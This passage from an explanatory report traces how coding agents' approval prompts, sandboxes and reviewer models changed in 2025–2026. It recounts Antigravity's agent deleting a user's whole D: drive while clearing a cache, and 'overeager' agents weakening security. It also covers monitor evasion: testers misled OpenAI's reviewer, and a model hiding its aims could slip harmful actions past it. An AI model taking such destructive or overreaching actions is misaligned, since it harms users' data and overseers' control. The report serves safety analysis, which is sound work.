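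Better approval prompts might help too. *Claude Code*'s prompts, like those of other agents, mostly show a command, which can reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports the paper analysed, 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information about what would happen to their files.

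Hossain and colleagues tested how much the design of the approval prompt matters. Their most detailed version quoted the user's original restriction, showed the exact action and linked it to the relevant earlier steps. Volunteers approved 24% of unsafe actions with this version, compared with 55% with the conventional prompt. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate actions, and a typical decision took about 33 seconds instead of 16. Few developers would spend half a minute on each of 50 prompts, so this approach makes sense only if something else, such as a sandbox, has removed most of them.

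### More work between interruptions

Anthropic also argued that auto mode makes people more productive. Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it shipped about 25% more pull requests, and Claude Code worked nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

The first figure is a correlation among people who chose to adopt auto mode. They may already have been the heaviest users, or had work that suits an unattended agent, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work. The second figure follows almost directly from removing the prompts. It shows that auto mode delivers the convenience Anthropic promised, which is a legitimate reason to change a default, but it doesn't measure whether the change made users safer.

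## OpenAI Codex: a sandbox first, then automatic review

In 2025, OpenAI made a sandbox the recommended setting for Codex, about a year before auto mode became Claude Code's default. The sandbox removes most approval prompts and leaves the user to answer the rest, an approach that Anthropic's study didn't test. OpenAI didn't release a reviewer model until April 2026, and users have to opt in to it.

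### April 2025: three modes, starting with the strictest

OpenAI launched Codex CLI, the terminal version of the agent, in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025). It had three modes. FreeAcademy's *Approval Modes* describes Suggest as the default. In Suggest, Codex could read any file in the project but had to ask before every edit and shell command. Auto Edit let it edit files without asking. Full Auto also let it run commands without asking, but in a sandbox with no network access. Users had to start Codex with `--approval-mode full-auto` to use this mode, according to OpenAI's original instructions.

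Codex therefore began about as strict as Claude Code, and stricter about edits than Cursor and Copilot.

Over the next few months, OpenAI replaced the modes with two separate settings. The sandbox mode limits what a command can do. Its options are `read-only`; `workspace-write`, which allows changes inside the project folder; and `danger-full-access`, which has no limits. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask for approval. In mid-2025, Codex started by default with a read-only sandbox and the `untrusted` policy, which let known-safe read commands run and required approval for anything that could make a change, so new users still saw a prompt before an edit.

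### August 2025: Auto becomes the recommendation

On 6 August 2025, OpenAI (2025) laid the groundwork for a looser default by reworking Codex's start-up screens to prepare for "per-directory approval settings". Two days later, OpenAI (2025) was testing builds of version 0.20.0. The new recommendation probably reached users in that version or one close to it.

Codex now checked at launch whether the folder was under version control. If it was, Codex recommended Auto mode, which let the agent edit files and run commands in that folder without asking. For other folders, it recommended Read Only. OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* called Auto "a powerful default". On 15 September, OpenAI presented the choice as three simplified levels: read-only, auto and full access.

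Auto was close to April's Full Auto. Both let the agent edit files and run commands without asking, inside a sandbox with the network off. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* supports the comparison. It reports that when OpenAI deprecated the `--full-auto` flag in 2026, the flag did nothing in interactive sessions because the permissions it selected were already the default. In the roughly four months between Full Auto and Auto, the loosest of the three original modes became the one OpenAI recommended for most programming work.

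Codex would not have a reviewer model for about another seven months. If a developer asked for a login page, the agent could write the code, run the tests and fix what failed without a person or a model checking any step beforehand. The operating system restricted only where commands could write and whether they could use the network. OpenAI argues that the sandbox "reduces approval fatigue" because the user approves a boundary once instead of confirming every low-risk command.

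### The limits that came with Auto

Much of the sandbox's protection comes from blocking network access. Under Auto, Codex has to ask before it installs a package or pushes to a remote repository, two actions that Cursor's sandbox has often allowed since February 2026. Codex's web search is a separate tool that doesn't give commands network access. By default it searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, which reduces the agent's exposure to hostile text. OpenAI still tells users in *Agent approvals & security* to treat the results as untrusted, and full access switches the search to live pages.

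Some folders inside the project also stay read-only:

- `.git`, including the git hooks
- `.codex`, which holds the project's Codex settings
- `.agents`

A commit writes to `.git`, so it needs approval under Auto, unlike in Cursor's sandbox. The protection on `.git` doesn't cover uncommitted work, which a command inside the sandbox can still delete or overwrite.

OpenAI added the protection for `.codex` in version 0.74.0, in December 2025, according to its *Codex changelog* (2026). The following month, version 0.78.0 began loading a project's own settings from that folder. Without the protection, an agent could have written there and changed the rules for its next session.

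The sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. According to Vaughan, commands in `workspace-write` mode can read files anywhere on the computer, including a private key in another folder. With the network off, a command can't send the key anywhere, but this protection weakens each time someone approves a request for internet access. Users can add rules that make particular files unreadable.

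Codex may also stay in read-only mode until the user confirms that they trust the folder. At first, if the user declined, a bug made Codex block every write instead of asking for approval. OpenAI fixed this in November 2025 with *Handle "Don't Trust" directory selection in onboarding (#4941)*, and Codex then asked before making changes in such folders. By March 2026, OpenAI (2026) was saying that folder trust was no longer meant for choosing between read-only and write access, although the documentation in June still mentioned a read-only start.

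OpenAI also made full access slightly harder to choose. Version 0.47.0, released on 17 October 2025, added a warning for anyone turning on full access, according to GitClear's *Codex*. In December, version 0.77.0 let administrators restrict which sandbox modes their members could use.

Codex's cloud version works similarly on OpenAI's machines. During setup, it can use the network to install what the project needs. OpenAI then removes any secrets configured for setup, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

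### April 2026: a second agent answers the remaining requests

By late March 2026, Codex had an experimental feature called Smart Approvals, introduced in version 0.115.0, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026). OpenAI announced its finished reviewer on 23 April in *Auto-review is a new mode that lets Codex work longer* (2026), promising fewer approvals and safer execution, including during long tasks.

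Auto-review leaves the sandbox as it is. The agent has the same folders and the same network block, and the only change is who answers when it asks to go further. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that go to the reviewer:

- shell commands that need to run outside the sandbox
- network requests that the sandbox has blocked
- edits outside the folders where Codex may write
- calls to connected apps and MCP tools that need approval
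- visits to a new website in Codex's browser

Anything the sandbox already permits runs without review. Other actions go to the automatic reviewer, with one exception: requests to use an app through Computer Use, the feature that lets Codex operate other programs on the desktop, still go to the user.

This makes the reviewer's job narrower than in Claude Code's auto mode, where most shell commands went to the reviewer. Codex relies on the sandbox to contain a routine test run and uses the reviewer only for actions with effects outside the sandbox.

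### How the reviewer decides

The reviewer is also a Codex agent. It receives a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action awaiting approval. It doesn't see the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to look things up, though it rarely does.

Anthropic's March design withheld the tool results and the agent's explanations from its reviewer. Codex's reviewer can check what the agent has looked up, but it may also see a hostile web page that the agent has read and the agent's written justification for its next step.

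The reviewer then rates the action's risk and how clearly the user authorised it. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy allows them. It can approve a high-risk action only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids it. Under the policy, it must deny critical-risk actions. The main risks the policy covers are leaked data, searches for passwords or other credentials, lasting changes that weaken security, and destruction that the user can't undo.

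OpenAI publishes the reviewer's policy text with Codex's source code, so anyone can read it. Users can substitute their own wording, and a company's version takes precedence over an employee's.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explained in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI used a separate agent as the reviewer because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval request as an obstacle. A reviewer with a single question to answer is also easier to test and improve. At launch, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Stronger models were better in OpenAI's tests at spotting risk and working out what the user wanted, so the low setting presumably traded some accuracy for speed or lower cost.

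### Denials, failures and overrides

When the reviewer denies an action, Codex gives the main agent the reason and tells it not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a substantially safer route or stop and ask the user.

Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. By November, Claude Code's unattended runs did not stop after repeated denials. Stopping is inconvenient when the agent is working overnight, but much safer if someone has manipulated it.

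If the review breaks down, for instance because Codex can't read the reviewer's answer, the action doesn't run. It also doesn't run if the review times out, though Codex tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action was unsafe.

A user who disagrees with a denial can type `/approve` and pick the action from a list of up to ten recent denials. This permits one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. The user would then have to run the command by hand or change the settings.

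### What happens to 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrated the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Asked to leave the sandbox and went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied by the reviewer | 7 |
| Denied, after which Codex continued by a safer route | 4 |
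| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

The user saw three approval prompts with Auto-review and would have seen 720 with manual approval. This 240-fold reduction is consistent with OpenAI's claim that sessions stop for approval "roughly 200x less often".

In the first row, the sandbox handled 9,280 of the 10,000 actions, about 93%, without asking for approval. Some only read files and would never have caused a prompt, but every edit and command among them would have under April 2025's Suggest mode. The big reduction in prompts may well have come with the August 2025 change, and the reviewer then removed most of what was left. The reviewer never examined the actions the sandbox handled, so their safety depended on the sandbox and the main agent.

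OpenAI called the snapshot illustrative and warned that the ratios depend on the work, the environment and the sandbox settings. Its own setup probably sends the reviewer fewer requests than a less prepared team's would. In May, OpenAI (2026) described how it runs Codex on its employees' computers. It turns on Auto-review, prohibits full access, adds employees' usual development folders to the sandbox and approves a list of expected internet addresses in advance. Commands that only read a proposed change on GitHub can run outside the sandbox without asking for approval.

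OpenAI advises users in that position to adjust the sandbox boundary first, for example by adding a scratch folder the agent uses often, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve many routine requests.

### Test scores, and what they leave out

OpenAI measured usability on real requests and safety mostly on invented ones, because dangerous actions were too rare in its employees' work.

| Test | Result |
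|---|---|
| Requests to leave the sandbox that the reviewer approved (real sessions, March 2026) | 99.1% |
| Overeager actions denied (synthetic cases) | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections denied: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets, uploading data (synthetic cases) | 99.3% |
| Harmful sessions in which the reviewer would have rejected at least one action (hard version of MonitoringBench) | 96.1% |

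An "overeager" agent goes too far without anyone attacking it, by moving data the user didn't mean to share, weakening security or doing something irreversible. The reviewer let through about one in ten of these cases. This is the weakest of the four results and probably the most relevant to ordinary users, who will encounter an overeager agent more often than an attacker.

The 99.3% figure covers only three kinds of attack. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. OpenAI said the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. If so, the lower figure partly reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful.

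OpenAI measured the 99.1% on actions that users had approved, so any refusal by the reviewer counted against it. Some of those refusals may have been correct if users were approving actions without reading them, a habit that was one of OpenAI's reasons for building the feature.

The post gives no sample sizes for the safety tests. The outside tests by Trajectory Labs and by Yang and colleagues had less favorable results, although they were harder or tested different things. A 90% catch rate on invented overeager actions evidently doesn't carry over to cases where the user has a limit in mind but hasn't stated it.

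Trębacz and colleagues wrote that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security" and that both human and automated testers had found ways to mislead it into approving commands. OpenAI was working on these cases but didn't expect a system of this kind ever to offer firm guarantees. Auto-review is also not a reliable defense against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

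### OpenAI's case: too many prompts make people less safe

OpenAI argued that approval prompts create risks of their own, because frustrated users respond in one of three ways.

**They switch to Full Access.** The sandbox then no longer blocks malicious code or data theft. The model's training still discourages harmful actions, but nothing on the computer enforces that.

**Users write rules that are too broad.** An "allow" rule in Codex lets matching commands run outside the sandbox with no prompt. OpenAI found that "a sizable minority" of its own users had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One employee had permanently allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which lets the agent start a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

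**They approve requests they don't understand,** because they lack the expertise, are tired of being asked, or both.

OpenAI added that a developer running several agents can't stop every few minutes to authorise a harmless network request.

The second point has the best evidence, since OpenAI looked at actual rules and Anthropic later reported the same habit among Claude Code users. For the first, OpenAI gave no data on how many people had moved to Full Access or whether prompts were the reason. The third is plausible given Anthropic's experiment, published more than three months later, but OpenAI offered no measurement of its own.

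If the argument is right, it also applies to people who never open the permissions menu, since they keep getting prompts and may end up approving them blindly. OpenAI didn't make Auto-review the starting mode for customers, although the company called it "a safer default for deploying coding agents" and reported that it accounted for most internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured by how much text the models processed.

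### The user is still the default reviewer

In June 2026, OpenAI documented `"user"` as the default value of `approvals_reviewer`, the setting that determines who answers approval requests. Anyone who wanted the reviewer model to answer them had to change the value to `auto_review`.

That was still the case in early September. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks and lists the user as the reviewer in that mode. In the ChatGPT desktop app, Auto-review isn't available by default, in the sense used for VS Code's Autopilot, because people have to enable it in the settings before it appears in the permissions menu. Enabling it doesn't select it or affect existing chats.

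*Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Releasebot's collection of OpenAI's release notes, lists no new default reviewer between late October and 18 November. The user was therefore probably still the default reviewer in late 2026, by which time Cursor and Anthropic had both assigned most reviewing to a model for new users.

The table shows the four test actions for someone who has written no rules and left the network setting alone.

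| Date and mode | Edit a project file | Run the tests | Install a package | Push to a remote repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Suggest (starting mode) | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| September 2025, Auto (recommended for version-controlled folders) | No prompt | Runs in sandbox | Asks | Asks |
| Late 2026, Ask for approval | No prompt | Runs in sandbox | Asks | Asks |
| Late 2026, Auto-review (optional) | No prompt | Runs in sandbox | Reviewer decides | Reviewer decides |
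| Late 2026, Full access (optional) | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |

The second and third rows are identical because the recommended mode handled these four actions the same way for more than a year, while OpenAI rearranged the settings around it.

### August 2026: one new flag and two old settings removed

Version 0.147.0, released on 7 August, added the flag `--approve-for-me`. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, it turns on Auto-review for a single session without changing the user's approval policy. Users previously had to configure several settings, and if they missed one, approval requests still went to them. The flag makes Auto-review easier to turn on, but users still have to opt in.

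The same release removed `--full-auto` from `codex exec`, the command for running Codex from a script. Scripts can still get the same access with `--sandbox workspace-write`, so the removal did not make the default stricter. The new wording describes the agent's access more accurately than `--full-auto`, which suggested more freedom than it gave.

Since version 0.147.0, Codex has asked whether the user trusts a new folder before loading any settings stored there. If the user declines, Codex ignores the project's configuration, rules and MCP servers. Vaughan connects the change to a known vulnerability that let a malicious project start an attacker's MCP servers without an approval prompt.

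On 20 August, version 0.149.0 retired the `untrusted` approval policy, which had been part of Codex's default in mid-2025. Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, found in testing that Codex refused to start a session if the old value was still in the settings. An error message is better than a silent switch to a looser policy, but Codex asks for approval less often under the suggested replacement, `on-request`. With `untrusted`, a developer could let Codex edit the project freely and still approve each command that might change something. With `on-request`, Codex doesn't ask about commands that stay inside the sandbox. Users who want those prompts back can choose the read-only sandbox, which also makes Codex ask about edits, or write rules for particular commands such as `git push`. Crosley notes that OpenAI's guide describes these rules as covering commands outside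 the sandbox, so they may not restore every prompt.

But the same release made approvals stricter in projects that the user has marked as untrusted. OpenAI deleted the list of known-safe commands, and in those projects Codex now asks about every command unless a rule allows it. The release also fixed a bug that could silently switch a resumed session to the current defaults instead of keeping its original permissions.

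### Sandboxes that fail closed

A sandbox sometimes can't tell whether a command may open a file, for example on an unusual network drive. Before version 0.150.0, Vaughan writes, Codex's sandboxes on Linux and Windows let the command through in that situation, while the one on macOS blocked it. Version 0.150.0 blocks it on all three, which engineers call failing closed. Vaughan's article is a secondary account and puts the removal of `--full-auto` several versions too late, so that version number is less certain than the others. The change matters more in Codex than it would in most agents because so many of Codex's actions have no other check.

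OpenAI was still fixing security gaps in November. From version 0.169.0, `codex exec` ignores an untrusted folder's settings and MCP servers unless a developer adds `--trust`, even when a script has given it permission to write there. Five days later, version 0.170.0 fixed a bug that could remove sandbox restrictions from an agent's permission updates or from additional agents it started. By then, OpenAI had also documented `prompt-user`, a type of command rule that requires fresh approval from a person.

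## Gemini CLI, Gemini Code Assist and Antigravity: Google's defaults

Google never loosened the starting mode of Gemini CLI, its terminal agent. More than a year after its June 2025 release, a new session still required approval before editing a file or running a shell command. Coding agents' defaults therefore did not all change in the same way. But Google launched a second agent, Antigravity, with a looser recommended setting in November 2025, and in May 2026 it told Gemini CLI's individual users to switch to the Antigravity products.

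### Gemini CLI: the same starting mode throughout

Google's *Core concepts* defines three approval modes. In Default, the agent asks before any action that could have an impact, such as writing a file or running a shell command. In Auto-edit, it changes files without asking but still asks about shell commands. In YOLO, which Google describes as "High risk, high speed", it runs every tool without asking.

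By August 2025, users could start in the bypass mode with the flag `--yolo`. That month a member of the project, bulkypanda (2025), added a flag that could also select auto-edit, because "--yolo can be too much sometimes".

Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026) cover versions 0.4.0 (September 2025) to 0.54.0 (6 August 2026) and announce no new starting mode. Google's *Gemini CLI settings (/settings command)* still listed `default` as the default approval mode in July 2026. Users could save auto-edit or plan mode as their own default, but they had to select YOLO mode on the command line. Claude Code, by contrast, lets users save its bypass mode as a default.

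In May 2026, version 0.44.0 merged several "Auto modes" into one, but the starting mode was still the same in the July settings. The release note doesn't mention approvals and may concern the automatic choice of model, which Google had added the previous October.

### What changed around that mode

Google gave users more ways to reduce prompts selectively. Version 0.18.0, in November 2025, included an experimental policy engine, which users had to switch on. Two weeks later, version 0.20.0 let them save an "Always Allow" answer, including for particular shell commands. As the guide *The Cartographer* explains, policy rules can match a tool's name, the opening words of a command or a pattern in the tool's inputs, so a user could let `npm test` run without a prompt but keep the prompt for `npm install`. These changes did not affect users who had saved no answers or rules.

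From version 0.24.0, in January 2026, Gemini CLI treated folders as untrusted by default. An untrusted folder allows only the default and plan modes, according to Inventive HQ's *How to use YOLO mode*, so people who routinely used `--yolo` had to trust a folder first. In May, Google began enforcing folder trust in unattended runs too.

Plan mode, in which the agent researches and proposes a plan before changing anything, arrived in Gemini CLI in February 2026. The release notes for version 0.34.0, a month later, describe it as "now enabled by default". As with Autopilot in VS Code, this meant that the mode was available by default, not that sessions started in it. Users enter it by pressing Shift+Tab or typing `/plan`, according to Google's *Plan Mode*. To start every session in plan mode, they had to change the default approval mode, as Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*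 explains.

Google also released new versions of the sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows in March and April 2026. The release notes contain no announcement that the sandbox became the default, and it is unclear from them whether YOLO mode turned one on. In Cursor and Codex, sandboxing had replaced most approval prompts, but Google's definition of Default mode has no exception for sandboxed commands.

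### Code Assist's auto-approve mode was older than March 2026

Gemini Code Assist works inside editors such as VS Code and IntelliJ. Its agent mode entered preview in VS Code on 25 June 2025, according to Google's *Release notes* (2025). The agent presented a plan before changing anything, and the user could edit, approve or deny each change. Google promised the next month in *New in Gemini Code Assist* that the agent "never acts blindly".

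The IntelliJ preview had an Auto Approve mode by 31 July 2025, according to a release note copied in Devicebase's *Use Gemini Code Assist agent mode in IntelliJ (Preview)* (2025). Google later brought the option to the stable IntelliJ version and told users in *What's new in Gemini Code Assist* that they could review the agent's changes and roll them back afterwards.

*Unleash Your Development Superpowers* (Chaturvedi and Kapoor, 2026), published on 10 March 2026, listed "Agent Mode with Auto Approve" among recent additions. The trade article *Gemini Code Assist gets agent auto approve inline diffs and custom commands* reported that Google had shipped the updates that day. But Chaturvedi and Kapoor's list combined features with different release dates. One of them, Finish Changes, had become generally available in VS Code on 4 March, according to Google's (2026) release notes. The 10 March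 date is therefore when Google promoted auto-approve, not when the mode first appeared.

Users had to turn it on, so the default didn't change. The Machine Herald's *VS Code Shifts to Weekly Releases and Introduces Autopilot Mode* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that the VS Code setting is called `geminicodeassist.agentYoloMode` and works only in trusted workspaces. It also quotes Google's documentation as calling the feature "extremely dangerous" and warning that users can't reverse changes made outside the editor. The earlier reassurance about rolling back changes therefore doesn't fully apply, because a terminal command can affect much more than the project.

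### Antigravity starts with a looser recommendation

Google launched Antigravity as a free preview on 18 November 2025, alongside its Gemini 3 Pro model. Its agents could use the editor, the terminal and a browser, and several could work at once "without constant human intervention", according to TechBriefly's *Google launches Antigravity for Gemini 3 Pro* (2025).

Google argued in its launch post that "scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious". Antigravity's agents instead produced what Google called artifacts, such as task lists, implementation plans, screenshots and browser recordings. The user could check and comment on these while the agent kept working.

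The first launch included a choice of how much freedom to give the agent. Kasadara's *Google Antigravity Agentic Development Platform Setup Guide* (2026) describes three of the options:

- **Agent-driven development:** the agent takes the lead.
- **Agent-assisted development:** the agent works alongside the developer and occasionally asks for a review.
- **Review-driven development:** the user reviews the agent's work much more often.

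A fourth option let users combine the settings themselves. Altamira, in its walkthrough of the setup, lists agent-assisted development as the recommended choice.

Each option combined two separate policies, according to the early documentation copied in *Agent modes settings*. The review policy determined whether the agent had to wait for the user to read its plan. The terminal policy had three values. Off required approval for every command outside an allowlist, Auto let the agent decide whether to ask before running a command, and Turbo ran commands automatically.

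The March part of Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept* (2026) reports that Antigravity's default terminal policy was Auto, which ran commands such as `ls` and `npm test` without a prompt but required approval for `rm -rf` and `chmod`. Agentpedia has since cautioned that it could not re-verify some of the March details.

Agentpedia attributed these decisions to an internal safety classifier, but Google's documentation attributed them to the agent. A user's bug report, *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect*, mentions a `SafeToAutoRun` flag in the tool call, which suggests that the model proposing a command also rated that command's safety. If so, Auto lacked the separate reviewer that OpenAI later built into Codex.

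Antigravity's recommended setting was probably the loosest among the five companies' main products at the time. Cursor and Codex also ran many commands without approval, but inside a sandbox, while Copilot and Claude Code mostly required approval. Google had not loosened any approval settings in Gemini CLI, but a developer who switched from it to Antigravity and accepted the recommended setting would have seen fewer prompts.

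### The deleted D: drive

Nine days after the launch, Antigravity reportedly erased a user's entire D: drive. The user, identified publicly as Tassos M, had asked the agent to clear a project's cache. The agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the drive, instead of deleting only the cache folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive While Clearing Project Cache*, attempts to recover the files largely failed. Windows Central reported that the user posted an 11-minute video of the damage.

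TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* notes that the deletion happened in Turbo mode. Agentpedia adds that the user had turned Turbo on and that the `/q` in the command suppressed Windows' confirmation prompt. The incident is therefore evidence about a bypass mode, not about Antigravity's default.

The Auto setting might have stopped the command, since it reportedly asked before similar deletions. But the agent would have had to recognise the danger, and it had apparently mistaken a whole drive for a cache folder. Checking a plan might not have helped either, because the user did want to clear the cache. The error was in the raw tool call, the part that Google's launch post had presented as tedious to read. A sandbox restricting the agent to the project folder would have blocked the deletion even if nobody had noticed the error.

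Google said it knew of the report and was investigating. Antigravity later gained a terminal sandbox on macOS, which users had to turn on. BestHub's *How Google Antigravity's New Terminal Sandbox Stops AI Agents from Deleting Files* presents it as protection against this kind of accident, but doesn't show that Google built it in response. A macOS sandbox also couldn't have helped this user, whose computer ran Windows. Windows users had to wait much longer, because Antigravity's terminal version needs an August 2026 Windows update to run its sandbox.

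In July 2026 another Windows user reported, in the forum post *CRITICAL BUG*, that Antigravity had wiped their C: drive. That report is unconfirmed.

### Users who turned prompts off and still got them

Many users in early 2026 had the opposite complaint, that Antigravity kept asking for approval after they had set terminal commands to Always Proceed, which should have removed the prompts. In *Auto Approve Broken*, a user reported that simple commands ran, but commands containing characters such as `|` or `;` almost always needed approval. Another user, in *Can AG build an auto accept for terminal commands?*, called pressing Run "a dayjob". The February bug report cited Cursor as the competitor that got this right.

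A faulty setting led some users towards workarounds that were riskier than the setting itself. One reply on the forum suggested allowing `*`, which matches every command, but warned that this "bypasses almost all safety checks". Other users patched Antigravity's files or installed extensions that clicked the approval buttons for them. Agentpedia warns that such extensions can also click "Always Allow", which creates permissions that last beyond the session.

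In July 2026, users still reported approval prompts in Antigravity's Turbo mode. A reply in *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken* explained that web addresses had separate permissions and that some commands could trigger a check at the sandbox's boundary.

### Google recommends more review

By May 2026, Google had switched its recommendation to a stricter option, Review-driven development. The setup guide *Google Antigravity*, which follows Google's tutorial as of 6 May, lists it alongside Secure mode, Agent-driven development and a custom configuration. The agent-assisted option, which Google had recommended in January, was no longer listed.

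Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, a July tutorial for the code-editor version, told users to choose Review-driven development "for now". In August, *Google Antigravity*, a page in the documentation for Google's app-building toolkit Flutter, made the same recommendation and said the agent would ask the user to approve each command. Neither tutorial gives a reason for the recommendation. The drive deletion is one possible reason, but Google didn't connect it to the recommendation.

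Cursor moved the other way that May, making Auto-review its recommended default within weeks of Google's stricter advice.

In August 2026, the terminal policy in Google's settings for organisations defaulted to "Always proceed", with the sandbox disabled, according to Google's *Configure AI developer tools settings*. But other defaults on the same screen prevented the agent from reading files outside its folders, using the browser or connecting to MCP servers. The terminal policy may set the most permissive mode employees can choose rather than the one they start in. If it does set the starting mode, business users began with far fewer prompts to approve commands than Google recommended to individuals.

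### Gemini CLI gives way to Antigravity CLI

On 19 May 2026, Google announced that Antigravity CLI would replace Gemini CLI. *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026) said that users now needed several agents working together and that a single product could serve them better, but it didn't mention approvals.

Google stopped serving free, Pro and Ultra users through Gemini CLI and the Code Assist editor extensions on 18 June, as Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms. Companies with Standard or Enterprise licences kept access to both. Gemini CLI also still worked with paid API keys, and Google was still releasing new versions of it in August.

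The replacement didn't loosen the terminal default. In August, Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* showed tool permission set to `request-review`, the sandbox off and no access to files outside the workspace. The September version of the tutorial also showed an agent mode called `default`. Agentpedia explains that in this mode the user reviews each file change before the agent makes it and approves terminal commands, much as in Gemini CLI.

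Antigravity CLI's bypass flag has the same name as Claude Code's, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The flag skips tool prompts, but since version 1.3.2 it no longer automatically approves the agent's plan in plan mode.

### October 2026: a reviewer, and a preset called Default

By October, the Antigravity app and IDE had four permission presets, according to Agentpedia's list, which is drawn from Google's documentation. All four let the agent edit workspace files without asking.

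- **Request Review** asks before every terminal command and uses no sandbox.
- **Default** runs commands in a sandbox and asks when one needs to leave it.
- **Auto (Preview)** uses the same sandbox, but a separate reviewer agent checks requests to leave it. MCP tools and web access still need the user's approval.
- **Turbo** runs everything without a sandbox and gives the agent access to the whole disk.

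Google added Auto to the app in version 2.23.0 on 12 October and to the CLI on macOS and Linux two days later. In the CLI, the reviewer lets safe, reversible commands run and sends irreversible or high-risk ones to the user. Auto resembles the Assisted permissions that Microsoft made generally available in VS Code the same month, but Antigravity also requires a sandbox. Google doesn't offer Auto to business accounts.

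Deny rules apply in every preset, including Turbo, so a user who turns off the prompts can still block `rm -rf`. However, that rule wouldn't have stopped the Windows command that erased the D: drive, because a rule covers only the commands it names.

The name Default suggests that new installations of the app start in that preset, but Agentpedia doesn't confirm it. Version 2.23.0 also added a permissions picker to the message box, according to Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so users can now change their preset without opening the settings. In a tutorial current in November, Google describes the app's setup as a choice of theme and plugins followed by the terms of use, with no step for permissions. If that description is complete, new users start with a preset they didn't choose. In the same tutorial, Google tells people who install the separate IDE to accept the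 defaults at every step, whereas in July's tutorial it told them to pick Review-driven development.

The table shows the four test actions for a user who has saved no rules.

| Date, product and mode | Edit a project file | Run the tests | Install a package | Push to a remote repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to August 2026, Gemini CLI (starting mode) | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
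| November 2025, Antigravity, agent-assisted (recommended) | Agent decides whether to seek review of its plan | Agent decides | Agent decides | Agent decides |
| Late 2026, Antigravity CLI, default mode | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Late 2026, Antigravity app, Request Review | No prompt | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Late 2026, Antigravity app, Default | No prompt | Runs in sandbox | Asks, because it needs the network | Asks, because it needs the network |
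| Late 2026, Antigravity app, Auto | No prompt | Runs in sandbox | Reviewer decides or asks | Reviewer decides or asks |
| Late 2026, Antigravity app, Turbo | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |

If the app does start in Default, Google ended 2026 with different initial settings for the same underlying agents, using a sandbox in the app and prompts in the terminal.

Google also reduced how much users review by default. Since 29 September, the IDE extension has automatically accepted pending edits in files other than the open one when the user sends a new message. In the main app, the agent produces an implementation plan when the user types `/plan`, according to the November tutorial. At launch, Google had offered plans and other artifacts as an alternative to reading tool calls, so users who don't ask for a plan lose part of that check. However, since version 2.31.0, released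 on 9 November, the browser agent has needed approval before downloading a file.

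## Coding agents that launched without prompts, and others that kept them

Some smaller coding agents run shell commands without asking for approval and have neither a sandbox nor a reviewer model to replace the prompt. Others still ask before most commands, even though the large products have stopped doing so.

In April 2026, *feat(desktop): safer defaults for builtin terminal agent presets* (saddlepaddle, 2026) described OpenCode, pi and mastracode as "YOLO-by-default", meaning that they launched without approval prompts, and said they had no startup option for a safer mode. It was a change to Superset, a desktop app that starts other developers' terminal agents. OpenCode's documentation and accounts of pi's documentation support the description, but for mastracode it comes only from Superset.

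### OpenCode loosened a default that was already permissive

In version 1, the open-source agent OpenCode allowed most actions without approval. OpenCode's *Permissions* lists three exceptions:

- The agent asked before touching anything outside the project folder.
- It asked when it had made the same tool call three times with identical input, a sign that it was stuck.
- It couldn't read `.env` files, which often contain passwords and keys.

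Version 2 removed the first two checks and turned the third into a prompt. According to OpenCode's *Permissions* for version 2, the agent can edit any file the user's account can, unless the user adds a rule. The `.env` prompt applies to the tool for reading files. A separate rule allows all shell commands, so `cat .env` would apparently print the file without a prompt. OpenCode's plan agent can't edit project files with its editing tools, but it can also run any shell command. Version 2 was current by 18 November 2026, when Releasebot's *opencode Updates & Release Notes* (2026) recorded version 2.3.2.

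OpenCode's *Security* policy calls the permission system "a UX feature" that helps users stay aware of what the agent is doing. The system isn't meant to isolate the agent, and OpenCode advises anyone who needs isolation to use a Docker container or a virtual machine. The policy also says that OpenCode asks before it runs commands or writes files, but it doesn't do so under the default settings.

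### Pi's author calls the prompts theatre

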